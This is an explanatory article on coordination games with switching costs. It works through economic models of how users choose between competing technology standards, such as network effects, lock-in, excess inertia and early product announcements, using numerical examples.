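# Coordination games with switching costs in the competition between technology standards and products

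## A game of network effects, intrinsic benefits and switching costs

Coordination games with switching costs are mathematical models of how people choose between incompatible products or technical standards. Someone choosing a messaging app considers how well it works, which app their friends and colleagues use, and how much message history they would lose and how many habits they would have to relearn by switching. Operating systems and screw threads involve the same kind of choice. A workshop that cuts one type of thread needs matching taps and gauges, and its customers need matching nuts. Economists and game theorists use the models to work out when a new option displaces an old one, when it dies out, and when the two coexist.

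The models combine three quantities. The intrinsic benefit of an option is how good it is when both options have the same number of users. The network effect is what a user gains from other people using the same option or a compatible one. The switching cost is the money or effort a user spends, or the data they lose, when changing options. A is the incumbent, the option most people use at the start, and B is the challenger that may displace it.

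### Two equilibria and two ways to rank them

In a coordination game, each player does better by matching the others. Suppose two friends, Mira and Tom, each pick a messaging app. App A is older and also sends ordinary text messages, so it is still somewhat useful to someone whose friend uses the other app. App B is better than A if both friends use it and useless otherwise. In each cell below, the first number is Mira's payoff and the second is Tom's.

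| | Tom uses A | Tom uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Mira uses A | 3, 3 | 2, 0 |
| Mira uses B | 0, 2 | 4, 4 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. This game has two equilibria in which neither friend chooses at random: both on A and both on B. Mira's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 if she alone left A, and from 4 to 2 if she alone left B. The mismatched cells are not equilibria, since either friend would gain by joining the other.

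John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between the two outcomes, and each can favour a different one. An option is payoff-dominant if everyone is better off when all use it than when all use the other. Here that is B, which gives each user 4, while A gives 3. An option is risk-dominant if it is the better choice when others are equally likely to use either. Here that is A, which gives Mira an average payoff of 2.5, while B gives her 2. If p is the chance that Tom uses B, Mira's average payoff is 4p from B and 3 − p from A, so B is the better choice for her only if p is above 0.6. The two criteria favour different apps because a mismatched user gets nothing from B but 2 from A. If a mismatched user got nothing from either app, B would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

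### Compatibility with other people and with one's own past

Mira and Tom have no app to give up, but most users in a contest between standards already use a product, and this ties them down in a different way from their friends' choices. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) trace both ties to compatibility in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*. Switching costs arise when a person wants their own successive purchases to work together. Network effects arise when a person wants compatibility with other users, to interact with them or use the same add-ons. A photographer with a bag of lenses for one camera mount faces a switching cost even if nobody else owns that mount. A teenager with a first phone has nothing to switch from but still wants the app that everyone at school has.

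Farrell and Klemperer define a network effect as one person's adoption both benefiting the other adopters and strengthening other people's incentive to adopt. They put the choice between two networks in a table much like the one above, with groups of users in place of the two friends. Each group gets more from an option when everybody uses it than when the group uses it alone. If that gain outweighs every group's own preference for A or B, they call the network effects strong, and then "all use A" and "all use B" are both Nash equilibria. If the effects are weaker, a group that likes B enough will use it whatever the others do.

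Network effects are direct when users deal with each other, as with a telephone or a language, and indirect when they work through suppliers of complements. Direct effects are often local. An instant-messaging user, for example, gains more when friends join than when strangers do. Indirect effects arise when more people buy a type of computer and developers write more software for it, or when more people buy a car model and more mechanics learn to repair it. Farrell and Klemperer caution that an indirect network effect exists only if a larger market works better than a small one. It is not enough that buyers like to have more sellers and sellers more buyers, because that is true of any market.

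Network effects are hard to measure. The survey reports Brynjolfsson and Kemerer's estimate that the installed base (the users who already have a product) accounted for up to 30% of the price of the leading spreadsheet in the late 1980s. Farrell and Klemperer add that this method risks mistaking unmeasured quality for a network effect, since good products also tend to have many users.

Switching costs can include the costs of buying new equipment, setting up a new relationship and learning a new product, as well as psychological costs. Two of Farrell and Klemperer's distinctions matter for the models. The first is between learning and transactional costs. A user incurs a learning cost only once, so someone who has learned both A and B can switch freely between them. A transactional cost, such as that of returning rented equipment and renting from another firm, recurs with each switch. The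 second is between real costs, which use up somebody's time or resources, and contractual costs, such as the loss of frequent-flyer points, where the user's loss is the airline's gain. This second distinction matters more for judging whether a switch is worthwhile for society than for predicting whether the user will make it.

Among the studies in the survey, Shum found that households switching brands of breakfast cereal behaved as if the switch cost them $3.43 on average, more than the price of any brand. Kim and colleagues estimated the switching cost for Norwegian bank loans at about 4% of the loan. Farrell and Klemperer criticize such studies for treating consumers as if they considered only the present purchase. A household that thinks ahead might stay with its brand for other reasons, which would then be mistaken for a switching cost.

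### The base model

A model by Roca, Draief and Helbing (2011), in *Percolate or die*, brings the three quantities together with very little machinery. Their examples of the contests they have in mind include railway gauges, keyboard layouts and Blu-ray against HD DVD. Each user holds either A or B and looks at the people whose choices matter to them, such as family, friends and co-workers. Write x_A for the share of those people who use A and x_B for the share who use B, so that x_A + x_B = 1. The payoffs are

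- q·x_A for a user of A,
- (1 − q)·x_B for a user of B.

The intrinsic benefit of A is q, a number between 0 and 1, and that of B is 1 − q. At q = 0.5 the options are equally good, and below 0.5 B, the challenger, is better. Since the two intrinsic benefits add up to 1, every cost in the model is expressed as a fraction of their total. Each option's intrinsic benefit is multiplied by its share of users, so an option that nobody else uses is worth nothing, even if its intrinsic benefit is high.

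Leaving A costs c_A and leaving B costs c_B. A user comparing the two options against a single other person therefore faces these payoffs:

| | Other person uses A | Other person uses B |
|---|---|---|
| A-user stays with A | q | 0 |
| A-user changes to B | −c_A | 1 − q − c_A |
| B-user stays with B | 0 | 1 − q |
| B-user changes to A | q − c_B | −c_B |

Roca and colleagues assume that users know these payoffs, see the current shares around them and choose whatever pays best against those shares. An A-user changes to B if

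(1 − q)·x_B − c_A > q·(1 − x_B).

Multiplying out puts −q·x_B on both sides, where it cancels, and leaves

x_B > q + c_A.

The same steps for a B-user give a change to A if

x_B < q − c_B.

The result is this simple because B's payoff minus A's, before switching costs, is exactly x_B − q. When one user in a hundred moves from A to B, B becomes more useful and A less useful, and this difference rises by 0.01 whatever the value of q.

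Now suppose that everyone meets everyone, so that each user sees the same shares as in the whole population. All A-users then face the same comparison, and so do all B-users. If B's starting share is above q + c_A, every A-user gains by switching, no B-user wants to switch, and B takes over the whole population, an outcome known as displacement. If the starting share is below q − c_B, all B-users switch to A and B dies out. If it is between these two thresholds, nobody switches and the two options coexist at their starting shares.

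The upper threshold, q + c_A, is the tipping share, the share of B-users above which an A-user gains by switching. The no-switch range runs from q − c_B to q + c_A, so its width is c_A + c_B. Without switching costs, the range shrinks to the single point q, where users are indifferent and the smallest change in B's share leads the whole population to adopt one option. (*Percolate or die* misprints this point as the starting share in its formula, but its later example uses q.) With switching costs, a small change that stays within the range causes no further switching. For example, if B's share rises from 30% to 32%, it stays at 32%.

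### An example with a better challenger

If q = 0.25, B is three times as good as A at equal numbers, and the single threshold without switching costs is 0.25. If both switching costs are 0.2, there are two thresholds, 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 and 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. The table shows how four starting shares evolve.

| B's starting share | A pays | B pays | Outcome without costs | Outcome with costs of 0.2 |
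|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.2425 | 0.0225 | B dies out | B dies out |
| 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.075 | B dies out | B stays at 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.225 | B takes over | B stays at 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.375 | B takes over | B takes over |

Switching costs protect the incumbent here. When the challenger, B, has 30% of users, it already offers a higher payoff than A, but the difference of 0.05 is too small to cover a switching cost of 0.2. Switching costs also protect B when it has only 10% of users, who would be better off on A but stay because of the cost of leaving. Whether lower switching costs help a better newcomer therefore depends on which cost falls. Lowering c_A, the cost of leaving A, reduces the share at which the market tips to B, while lowering c_B, the cost of leaving B, raises the share B needs in order to survive. If both costs fell to zero while B had 10% of users, B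 would disappear despite being the better option.

Suppose next that everyone uses A and gets 0.25 each. B's intrinsic benefit is 0.5 higher, so if everyone moved to B together, each would get 0.75, incur a one-time switching cost of 0.2, and end up with 0.55, a gain of 0.3. A person who moves alone gets nothing from B and ends up 0.45 worse off, 0.25 from the lost network benefit of A and 0.2 from the switching cost. Lowering the switching cost would not remove the obstacle, because a lone mover would lose 0.25 even if switching were free. Farrell and Klemperer describe this situation, in which users would gain by moving to a better equilibrium together but no one gains by moving alone. It is also a clear case of lock-in, where users stay with an option because of past choices, regardless of its current merit.

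If half the population switches to B at once, the movers are worse off in the first period. Each gets 0.375 from B less the switching cost of 0.2, or 0.175, compared with 0.25 before. The payoff to users still on A falls to 0.125, and they follow because B's share is above 0.45, so everyone ends up on the better option. The first movers would gain immediately only if more than 60% of the population switched together.

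How the cost of leaving A changes these results, with q still at 0.25, appears below.

| Cost of leaving A | Tipping share | Each user's gain if all move together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 | none | −0.3 |

At a switching cost of 0.4, everyone would still gain from moving to B together, but an A-user who sees the others split evenly would stay with A. As in Mira and Tom's game, payoff dominance and risk dominance favor different choices. Before costs, B is better on both criteria because a mismatch yields nothing on either side, so the switching cost alone makes staying safer. At a cost of 0.6, a joint move costs more than it gains, at least when counting only one period's benefits, but an A-user with nine in ten acquaintances on B would still switch.

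In the bottom row, c_A = 0.8 exceeds 1 − q = 0.75, so nobody leaves A even if everyone else uses B. The last A-user gets 0 by staying and 0.75 − 0.8 = −0.05 by moving. The tipping share is then above 1, which no challenger can reach. Likewise, if c_B exceeds q, the lower threshold is below zero and B's users never leave, however few they are.

### A cost paid once against a benefit received every period

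So far the switching cost has come out of a single period's benefit. That looks wrong for most real cases: a user pays to change once and then enjoys the new option for years. A small conversion repairs it. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of a benefit of 1 that arrives one period from now, and let c be the one-off cost. A gain of g in every period, starting now, is worth

g + d·g + d²·g + … = g / (1 − d).

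Switching is worthwhile if the discounted sum of the gains is more than c, so the gain per period must exceed c(1 − d). With c = 2 and d = 0.9, this threshold is 0.2, the figure in the example. A one-off cost of 2 is eight times an A-user's payoff per period when everyone uses A, but a cost that looks prohibitive compared with one period's payoff can be modest compared with the whole stream of payoffs.

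Patience makes a large difference. If d is 0.99, the same one-off cost of 2 becomes 0.02 per period and the tipping share falls to 0.27. If d is 0.5, the cost becomes 1 per period, which exceeds B's whole intrinsic benefit, and nobody ever leaves A. A shorter period of use also raises the tipping share. If a user has d = 0.9 but expects only five more periods of use, perhaps because the device will be obsolete by then, the present value of switching is only about 4.1 times the gain per period. The cost per period then rises to about 0.49 and the tipping share to about 0.74. These figures assume that the gain per period is constant, as it is when B's share doesn't change. A user who expects B to grow has more reason to switch.

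Lipman and Wang (2009), in *Switching costs in infinitely repeated games*, make the same distinction in their payoffs. They express the stream of benefits as an average per period but do not scale down the one-off switching cost. With a discount factor of δ, a switch costs ε relative to the whole stream and ε/(1 − δ) relative to a single period, or 0.2 and 2 in the example. They illustrate this with a firm that must print new menus to change its prices. The expense is trivial relative to the firm's value but may be large relative to a day's profit.

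They show that the size of a switching cost relative to one period's payoff can matter a great deal when a few players watch and respond to each other's moves. Two players repeat a coordination game in which they each get 3 if both pick one action, 1 if both pick the other and 0 if they differ. With no switching costs, very patient players can end up in equilibrium with any equal payoffs from 0.75 to 3. A player can secure 0.75 even against a hostile partner by choosing at random afresh each period. As periods get shorter, the switching cost can become very large relative to one period's payoff while staying tiny relative to the payoff from the whole game. The lower limit then drops to 0, because constant randomising means constant switching, and the players' payoffs no longer have to be equal. The base model has no counterpart to these threats, because a single user among thousands has little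 power to punish anybody. But there too, one has to state the length of a period before calling a switching cost small.

### What the base model leaves out

Users in the base model respond to the current shares of A and B and don't anticipate changes. In the example, an A-user stays when B's share is 0.40, but one who expected another tenth of the population to move to B would do better to switch now. Even with everyone on A, a shared belief that all were about to switch would be enough to make switching worthwhile, but the model doesn't include such beliefs.

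The model also assumes that nobody joins or leaves the population, and B's share is stable in the no-switch range only under that assumption. Newcomers face no switching cost, so they compare B's share with q alone. If B has 30% of users in the example, newcomers choose B while every existing A-user stays, so a steady flow of arrivals would raise B's share towards its tipping share.

The intrinsic benefits are fixed, so the game leaves out firms that cut prices or pay new customers to switch, although Farrell and Klemperer devote most of their survey to such firms. The benefits are also the same for everyone and worth nothing to someone who is the only user. If B, like a good text editor, gave its users an extra 0.5 per period even when nobody else used it, the tipping share in the example would fall from 0.45 to below zero, and the first users would switch without waiting for others.

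Real users interact with only some of the population. Roca and colleagues are mainly interested in the same model on a social network, where B can be rare in the population but common among one person's friends. Users also make mistakes, and enough mistakes in the same direction could push a population over a threshold that it would never cross through deliberate choice alone.

Finally, each user in the game must hold exactly one option. In practice, many people keep two messaging apps on one phone, which is called multi-homing, so they can try B without giving up A's network. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025), a study of a migration between social media platforms, describes multi-homing as turning a coordination problem into a series of independent decisions.

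## When users expect each other to move

Users in the base model don't anticipate each other's moves. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether users who do think ahead can still get stuck with a worse standard. If all users prefer B, know that the others do too, and decide in a known order, they all move. If each user's preferences are private, two users who would both like to move can both stay put.

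### Deciding in turn

In a two-user version of the earlier example, where B is three times as good as A, each user gets 0.25 if both use A, 0.75 if both use B and nothing if they differ. The first user decides whether to move to B. The second sees that decision and then makes their own. Neither can reverse a decision, and for now moving is free.

Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last decision. If the first user has moved, the second gets 0.75 by following and 0 by staying, and so follows. If the first user has stayed, the second gets 0.25 by staying and 0 by moving, and so stays. The first user therefore decides whether both end up on A or B, and picks B. When the two decide simultaneously, both staying on A is also an equilibrium, but here the first user knows that the second will follow.

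The argument extends to any number of users, n. When k people use an option, each gets a payoff of u_A(k) from A or u_B(k) from B, and both payoffs rise with k. If u_B(n) is greater than u_A(n), all n users move to B. Once the first n − 1 users have moved, the last one does best to follow. The user before the last can foresee this and so expects u_B(n) from moving, while staying gives at most u_A(n), the payoff when everyone uses A. Each earlier user, back to the first, makes the same comparison.

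A switching cost changes the condition to u_B(n) − c_A > u_A(n). In the base model this is

1 − q − c_A > q, or c_A < 1 − 2q.

With q = 0.25, everyone moves if the switching cost is below 0.5. At a cost of 0.4, users who think ahead all move even if B starts with no users, while users who look only at current shares would stay until B's share passed 0.65. At a cost of 0.6, the first user stays. In this game, then, a switching cost prevents only moves that would leave everyone worse off.

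### When preferences are private

Farrell and Saloner's second model has two users who don't know each other's preferences. Each can move to B on either of two dates and can't move back. On the second date, each knows what the other did on the first.

In a simple version, two users start on A, and each chooses whether to stay or move to B. Being on the same option as the other user is worth 1. Apart from that, B is better than A by an amount v, which differs between users. Each user knows their own v but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2. The switching cost is 0.5. A user who stays on A gets 0 if alone there and 1 if the other user stays too. A user who moves to B gets v − 0.5 if alone there and v + 0.5 if the other user also moves.

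A user with v below −0.5 won't move to B even if the other user has. A user with v above 1.5 would move even if the other were certain to stay on A. For users in between, the choice depends on what the other will do, and those with v above 0.5 would rather both be on B than both on A.

Let v* be the lowest v at which a user moves on the first date. For that user, moving and waiting must pay the same. After an early move the other user ends up on B with probability 0.625, the chance that their v is above −0.5, so moving pays v* − 0.5 + 0.625. Waiting pays v* + 0.5 if the other moves first, which has a probability of s = (2 − v*)/4, and 1 if nobody moves. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

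(1 − s)(v* − 0.5) = 0.375.

The left side is the gain from a joint move, multiplied by the chance that the other user would not have started it anyway. The right side is the value of using the same technology as the other user, multiplied by the chance that the other user never switches. The solution is v* = 1. Nobody waits and then starts a move on the second date, because by then it is too late for the other user to follow.

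The same calculation without a switching cost gives the middle column below.

| | Free to move | Moving costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the move | v above 0.41 (40% of users) | v above 1 (25%) |
| Moves only if the other has | v from −1 to 0.41 (35%) | v from −0.5 to 1 (37.5%) |
| Never moves | v below −1 (25%) | v below −0.5 (37.5%) |
| Prefers both on B to both on A | v above 0 (50%) | v above 0.5 (37.5%) |

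Farrell and Saloner call these bandwagon strategies. Two users with v = 0.9 and a moving cost of 0.5 would each get 1.4 if both moved and 1 if both stayed. But each is in the group that waits for the other, so neither moves. This is excess inertia, which means less movement than is best for the users together. Among pairs who both prefer B, one in nine gets stuck this way when moving costs 0.5, compared with about one in 23 when moving is free. The switching cost now causes some harm that it didn't cause when preferences were known. It raises the threshold for starting a move by 0.59, more than the cost itself, because it also means fewer people would follow.

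The same strategies can produce too much movement. If one user has v = 1.1 and the other has v = −0.4, the first moves and the second follows to avoid being alone on A. Their payoffs are then 1.6 and 0.1, a total of 1.7, down from 2 before they moved.

### Talking first

The two users with v = 0.9 could solve their problem if each said, before the first date, whether they would like both to move. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because they don't commit the sender or directly change anyone's payoffs. If both users say yes, both can move at once without fear of ending up alone. Neither has a reason to lie, since a user with v above 0.5 wants the joint move and a user with v below 0.5 wants to prevent it.

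When the answers differ, talk can make a move less likely. A user who hears "no" learns that the other's v is below 0.5. Only 40% of such users would follow, compared with 62.5% of all users, so the threshold for starting a move rises from 1 to 1.1. A user with v = 1.05 would move without hearing an answer, but stays after hearing "no". Farrell and Saloner found in their more general model that communication removes inertia between users who agree and increases it between users who disagree.

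The extra inertia has some benefits. In the example, talk keeps about 1.6% of all pairs from being stuck on A and prevents a successful move in about 1.3%. A little under half of those prevented moves would have lowered the pair's combined payoff. In another 1.9% of pairs, talk prevents an enthusiast from moving to B alone.

All this relies on users having a reason to tell the truth. *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* calls a game "self-signalling" if a player has no incentive to deceive the other about what they will do. Mira and Tom's choice of messaging app is such a game, because if Mira intends to stay on A, she wants Tom on A too. But suppose A ran faster with fewer people on it, so that Mira got 3.5 from A when Tom used B and 3 when he joined her. She would then want Tom on B whatever she meant to do herself, and would promise to move in either case, so Tom would learn nothing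 from the promise. Baliga and Morris (1998), in *Cheap Talk and Co-ordination with Payoff Uncertainty*, prove that talk cannot add equilibrium outcomes when a player's wishes about the other's action don't depend on the player's own action or type.

Industries often negotiate in standards committees, which can get everyone to move together. But members may each want a different standard, perhaps because they own patents on the one they prefer. Economists model this as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in. If two evenly matched sides are both unsure how long to hold out, holding out must be worth no more on average than giving in at once, since otherwise neither would ever give in. The expected loss from delay then cancels out the expected gain from winning. In a 2003 study of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards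 for the internet, Timothy Simcoe found longer delays where members had more patents or commercial interests at stake.

### Two newcomers at once

Users still on A may also face two incompatible new options, B1 and B2. They then risk choosing the losing option as well as moving too early.

In *Adoption Delay in a Standards War*, Rysman (2003) tried to explain why buyers held back when two equally fast but incompatible types of modem came out at the same time. The model has three firms that provide a service and many consumers. Each firm and consumer chooses standard B1, standard B2 or waiting. Each standard has a small group of enthusiasts who buy it immediately. A much larger group of ordinary consumers doesn't mind which standard wins, but wants several firms to adopt it because competition lowers prices.

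When one firm has adopted B1 and the ordinary consumers are still waiting, a second firm would earn 0.056 per period on B1, where it would share the enthusiasts, and 0.125 on B2, where it would have them to itself. Once the ordinary consumers join B1, two firms there earn 0.167 each. The second firm's choice therefore depends on how soon those consumers will join. If they join as soon as a standard is one firm ahead, each remaining firm has a 44% chance of adopting B1 in the next period and a 26% chance of adopting B2. If they wait until two firms have adopted the same standard, the chances are 31% for B1 and 46% for B2.

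Both patterns are equilibria. When consumers wait, firms tend to split between the standards. A lead of one firm is then a poor guide to the eventual winner, which gives consumers a reason to wait. If only one standard is available, the only equilibrium is for every consumer to adopt in the first period. An ordinary consumer's expected gain is then 0.85, compared with 0.48 in the equilibrium with waiting. Even with two standards, total welfare would be 13% higher than in the equilibrium with waiting if the ordinary consumers could agree on one standard from the start.

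The waiting equilibrium is fragile, though. Waiting for a second firm gives an ordinary consumer 0.484, compared with 0.482 for following the first lead. The wait is also usually short, since Rysman's probabilities imply a 76% chance that at least two firms choose the same standard in the first period. If the groups of enthusiasts are half as large, firms prefer to join the leader and the waiting equilibrium disappears. Tougher price competition between firms restores it. Rysman solved the model numerically for a few sets of values, so the results show that two standards can cause delay, but not how often they do.

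Consumers in that model give up nothing when they adopt. *Splintering and Inertia in Network Industries* (Kretschmer, 2007) combines the choice between old and new technologies with the choice between two new ones. Like Farrell and Saloner's model, it has two users and two dates. Each user places a high, moderate or zero value on each new technology, and only that user knows these values. The old technology, A, keeps its value even if one of the two users leaves, as it would if they were a small part of a large installed base.

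Suppose each of two users gains 1 from sharing a new option with the other, and moving costs 1.5. For each new option, a user has a 30% chance of being an enthusiast, who values it highly, and a 40% chance of valuing it moderately, enough to follow the other user there but not to go first. If B1 is the only new option, an enthusiast who moves at once has a 70% chance of sharing it, and so moves if B1 is worth more than 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8 to them. If B2 is also available and enthusiasts for either option move at once, the other user might already have gone to B2. The chance of sharing B1 then falls to 53.5%, so B1 has to be worth more than 0.965 to the enthusiast.

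An enthusiast who likes both newcomers also has a new reason to wait, since they may prefer to see which one the other user picks, whereas one who likes only B1 gains nothing from waiting.

Kretschmer concludes that a second newcomer can stop adoption entirely when the value of B1 is between the two thresholds. That seems too strong. If no other enthusiast moved early, there would be no risk of a clash, so the chance of being joined would return to 0.7, and an enthusiast who valued B1 at 0.9 would gain by moving. Some enthusiasts should therefore still move early, though fewer than with a single newcomer.

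In Kretschmer's model, a second newcomer always lowers expected welfare if it is a perfect substitute for the first, because it adds the risk that users will split between them but adds no variety. If users' tastes for the two are independent, the second newcomer can raise welfare when enthusiasts are rare, because it gives each user another chance of finding something they like enough to switch before others do.

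### More users and more chances to move

Farrell and Saloner's first result is fairly convincing for two large firms. But with a hundred users, the first must trust 99 others to reason correctly and to trust each other's reasoning. Not all of that trust is needed. If q = 0.25 and the switching cost is 0.2, the tipping share is 0.45, so only the first 45 users have to act on a forecast. Once they have moved, the rest gain by following even if they expect nobody else to. One large adopter whose move put 45% of everyone's contacts on B would remove the need for forecasts, which is why a big employer or manufacturer can start a bandwagon that an ordinary user can't.

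The model also counts only the payoffs that come after everyone has decided. If the hundred users decided one at a time, a month apart, the first to switch would spend almost three years earning less on B than they had on A. Even with no switching cost, it would take 67 months to make up the loss, so an impatient user wouldn't go first.

Firms aren't always ready to adopt a standard exactly on schedule. In *Adoption of standards under uncertainty*, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2005) show that arbitrarily small random variation in when firms are ready can make it impossible to coordinate on a better standard. In an earlier version of the paper, they define a firm's support ratio as the cost per period of supporting the standard divided by the gross benefit per period, and find that a standard is viable only if the firms' ratios add up to less than one. One way to see why is to consider a firm that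 plans to be ready a week earlier. It pays for an extra week of support, but it brings the benefits forward only if it would have been the last to be ready. Its chance of being last must therefore be at least as large as its support ratio, and these chances add up to one across all firms. If every firm has a ratio of 0.3, at most three firms can adopt the standard.

The most important assumption in getting users to move is that each has only one chance to do so. Biglaiser, Crémer and Veiga (2021) drop this assumption in *Should I stay or should I go?* In their model, a very large number of identical users start on A and get chances to move at random times, for example when they see an advertisement for B. They can refuse one chance and take a later one. No single user's move affects anyone else's decision, so everyone staying on A is an equilibrium unless a user would be better off on B with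 no other users than on A with all of them. Biglaiser and colleagues look for a second equilibrium in which everyone moves, and show that repeated chances make it harder to sustain, because a user who refuses one chance can let others go first and move later instead of being left on A for good.

The base model shows how large the difference is. Let chances arrive at a rate of m per year and let users discount the future at a rate of r. Biglaiser and colleagues leave out switching costs, but they are easy to add, with c_A standing for r times the one-off cost. If everybody takes their first chance, the share still on A after t years is e^(−mt), and B then pays 1 − q − e^(−mt) more than A. Taking a chance now instead of waiting for the next one adds (1 − q)/(r + m) − 1/(r + 2m) to a user's expected benefits, and paying the switching cost sooner costs c_A/(r + m). Moving at the first chance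 is therefore worthwhile if

q + c_A < m/(r + 2m).

With a single chance, the right side would be m/(r + m). If r is 5% and chances come once a year on average, the limit is 0.49 with repeated chances and 0.95 with a single one. Users with only one chance might therefore move even to a much worse challenger, for fear of being left behind on A. With repeated chances, the tipping share q + c_A has to be below about one half, so B must be the better choice for an A-user who sees the others evenly split. When q is 0.25, a switching cost of 0.2 meets this condition. A cost of 0.4 doesn't, although everyone would still gain from a joint move and users deciding in turn would make it. More frequent chances barely raise the limit, from 0.488 with one a year to 0.499 with one a month.

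Biglaiser and colleagues also consider users who can move whenever they like once they have heard of B. Each user then waits until B is worth as much to them as A, and nobody moves first unless B with no users is better than A with all of them, or users can agree on a date to switch. A challenger can sometimes gain by limiting its capacity, since users who fear being shut out have less reason to wait.

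With only two users, repeated chances to switch needn't prevent a move. *Switching Costs in Frequently Repeated Games* (Lipman and Wang, 2000) studies two players who can change their action at short intervals over a fixed length of time, with a small cost for each change. In one of its examples, relabelled here, each player gets 4 per unit of time if both use B and 2 if both use A. If their choices differ, the A-user gets 1 and the B-user gets 0. An A-user therefore gains 3 per unit of time by joining the other on B, and a B-user gains 2 by joining the other on A. Near the end, too little time is left for either gain to cover the cost of changing. Slightly earlier, there is enough time for a gain of 3 to cover it but not a gain of 2, so a mismatched A-user switches to B and a mismatched B-user stays.

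Lipman and Wang work backward from that point to show that a player who chooses B can count on the other to join, and that both use B throughout. This outcome is unique because B is risk-dominant as well as better for both. In Mira and Tom's game, A is risk-dominant, and both "always A" and "always B" remain equilibria.

If the two players disagree about which option is best, the one who would gain less by giving in gets their way. Suppose the players get 5 and 2 when both use A, 1 and 6 when both use B, and nothing when they differ. The first player would gain only 1 by giving in and the second would gain 2, so both use A from the start.

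## Users who arrive one after another

Many people who own a product never switch. The owner of a Standard 8 mm film camera might have kept it when Super 8 came out, while someone buying a first camera could choose either. B can then displace A only by attracting newcomers. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) ask when newcomers choose a technology that appears unexpectedly, and whether their choice is best for all users together. In *Notes on "Installed Base and Compatibility"*, Lai (2009) derives these conditions for a simple linear version of their model.

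### What the first newcomer compares

Suppose one million people arrive each year, and each picks A or B on arrival and keeps it for good. With x million users, A gives each user a benefit of s_A + g_A·x per year, and B gives s_B + g_B·x. The stand-alone benefit s is the benefit a user would get if no one else used the same option, and g is the amount each additional million users adds to every user's benefit. A has an installed base of M million users when B comes out.

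A newcomer also has to value future growth. If everyone who arrives later joins the same option, its network grows by a million users a year, and the extra benefit after t years is g·t. At a discount rate of r, this growing stream has a present value of g/r², the same as a constant g/r a year. With r at 10%, growth of a million users a year is worth as much as ten million extra users from the start. The first newcomer after B's launch therefore faces these yearly payoffs:

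| | Later arrivals choose A | Later arrivals choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer chooses A | s_A + g_A·M + g_A/r | s_A + g_A·M |
| Newcomer chooses B | s_B | s_B + g_B/r |

It is an equilibrium for all newcomers to choose B if

s_B + g_B/r ≥ s_A + g_A·M.

To check that all newcomers choosing B is an equilibrium, we only need to check the first newcomer, because later ones find B larger and A no larger. All newcomers choosing A is an equilibrium if s_A + g_A·M + g_A/r ≥ s_B. Both conditions can hold at once, in which case the outcome depends on what newcomers expect each other to choose. Expectations don't affect the outcome if only one condition holds.

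### Too little movement and too much

Let D be B's advantage in stand-alone benefit, s_B − s_A. Suppose each extra million users adds 1 to the yearly benefit of either option, and r is 10%. If all newcomers choose B instead of A, each gains D − M a year, because B gives D more but lacks A's M million existing users. Each existing A-user loses the benefit of A's future growth, worth 10 a year. After discounting, the endless flow of newcomers counts as much as ten million people today, so the total gain is 10(D − M) − 10M, which is positive only if D is more than 2M.

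| Installed base of A, in millions | B can win if D is at least | B is certain to win if D is above | Users gain in total if D is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

If the installed base is 5 million and B's stand-alone advantage is 12, a move to B would benefit users as a whole. But a newcomer who expects the others to choose A would get A's stand-alone benefit plus 12 from B, and the same benefit plus 15 from A, and so chooses A. If all newcomers expect the others to choose A, B fails even though users as a whole would be better off with it. This outcome is called excess inertia.

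When A has an installed base of 20 million and B has an advantage of 35, B wins whatever newcomers expect. Each newcomer gains 15 a year, a total of 150 after discounting, but the 20 million people left on A lose 10 each, a total of 200. This is called excess momentum, and it happens because newcomers don't take into account the losses of the people they leave behind.

Letting newcomers decide as a group would remove the inertia but not the momentum. They would choose B whenever D was above M, which is only half the advantage needed for a total gain. Farrell and Klemperer make the same point about two groups of users, the first already committed to A. If the second group coordinates well, any error is towards too much movement to B.

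Inertia can occur even when users expect others to follow them to a new technology. Suppose A gives each user a stand-alone benefit of 31 plus 1 for every million users it has, while B gives no stand-alone benefit but 4 for every million users. A already has 10 million users. The first newcomer gets at least 41 from A but at most 40 from B, even if everyone follows and B reaches 10 million users, so B cannot get started.

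Yet users as a whole would gain from B. Someone arriving t years after the launch would get 40 + 4t from a growing B, compared with 51 + t from a growing A. Users arriving in the first 3.7 years would lose, and all later ones would gain. After discounting, newcomers together would gain 190 a year and existing users would lose 100. The early adopters would suffer most of the loss from temporary incompatibility, and the people who would benefit most have not arrived yet.

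The opposite can also happen, with every newcomer choosing B even though only those who arrive in the first year are better off with it. Suppose A again has 10 million users and each million adds 1 to the benefit of using it, while B has no network effect but a stand-alone benefit 21 higher than A's. Measured above A's stand-alone benefit, the first newcomer gets 21 from B and at most 20 from A, and so chooses B. A then stops growing, and everyone who arrives later makes the same choice. Had A kept growing, someone who arrived five years after B's launch would have got 25 from A.

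Farrell and Klemperer note that faster market growth helps a challenger. If two million people arrived each year instead of one million, growth would be worth twice as much. In the table, B could then win against an installed base of 20 million with no stand-alone advantage, instead of needing an advantage of 10.

### Announcing a product early

A firm that can't change its product, B, may still increase the number of people free to choose it at launch by announcing it in advance. Some people who would have chosen A may wait for B, so B starts with more users and A has fewer.

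In the example where B gains 4 from each million users and cannot get started, its maker could announce it two years before launch, when A has 8 million users. If everyone who arrives in those two years waits, B starts with 2 million users and is worth 48 a year to the next newcomer, including expected growth. A still has 8 million users and is worth 39. The people who arrive on the day of the announcement wait longest, with nothing to use for two years. Discounting reduces B's value to them from 48 to 39.3, which is still slightly more than 39, so they wait too. The announcement therefore makes it possible for B to win, and users as a whole gain if it does.

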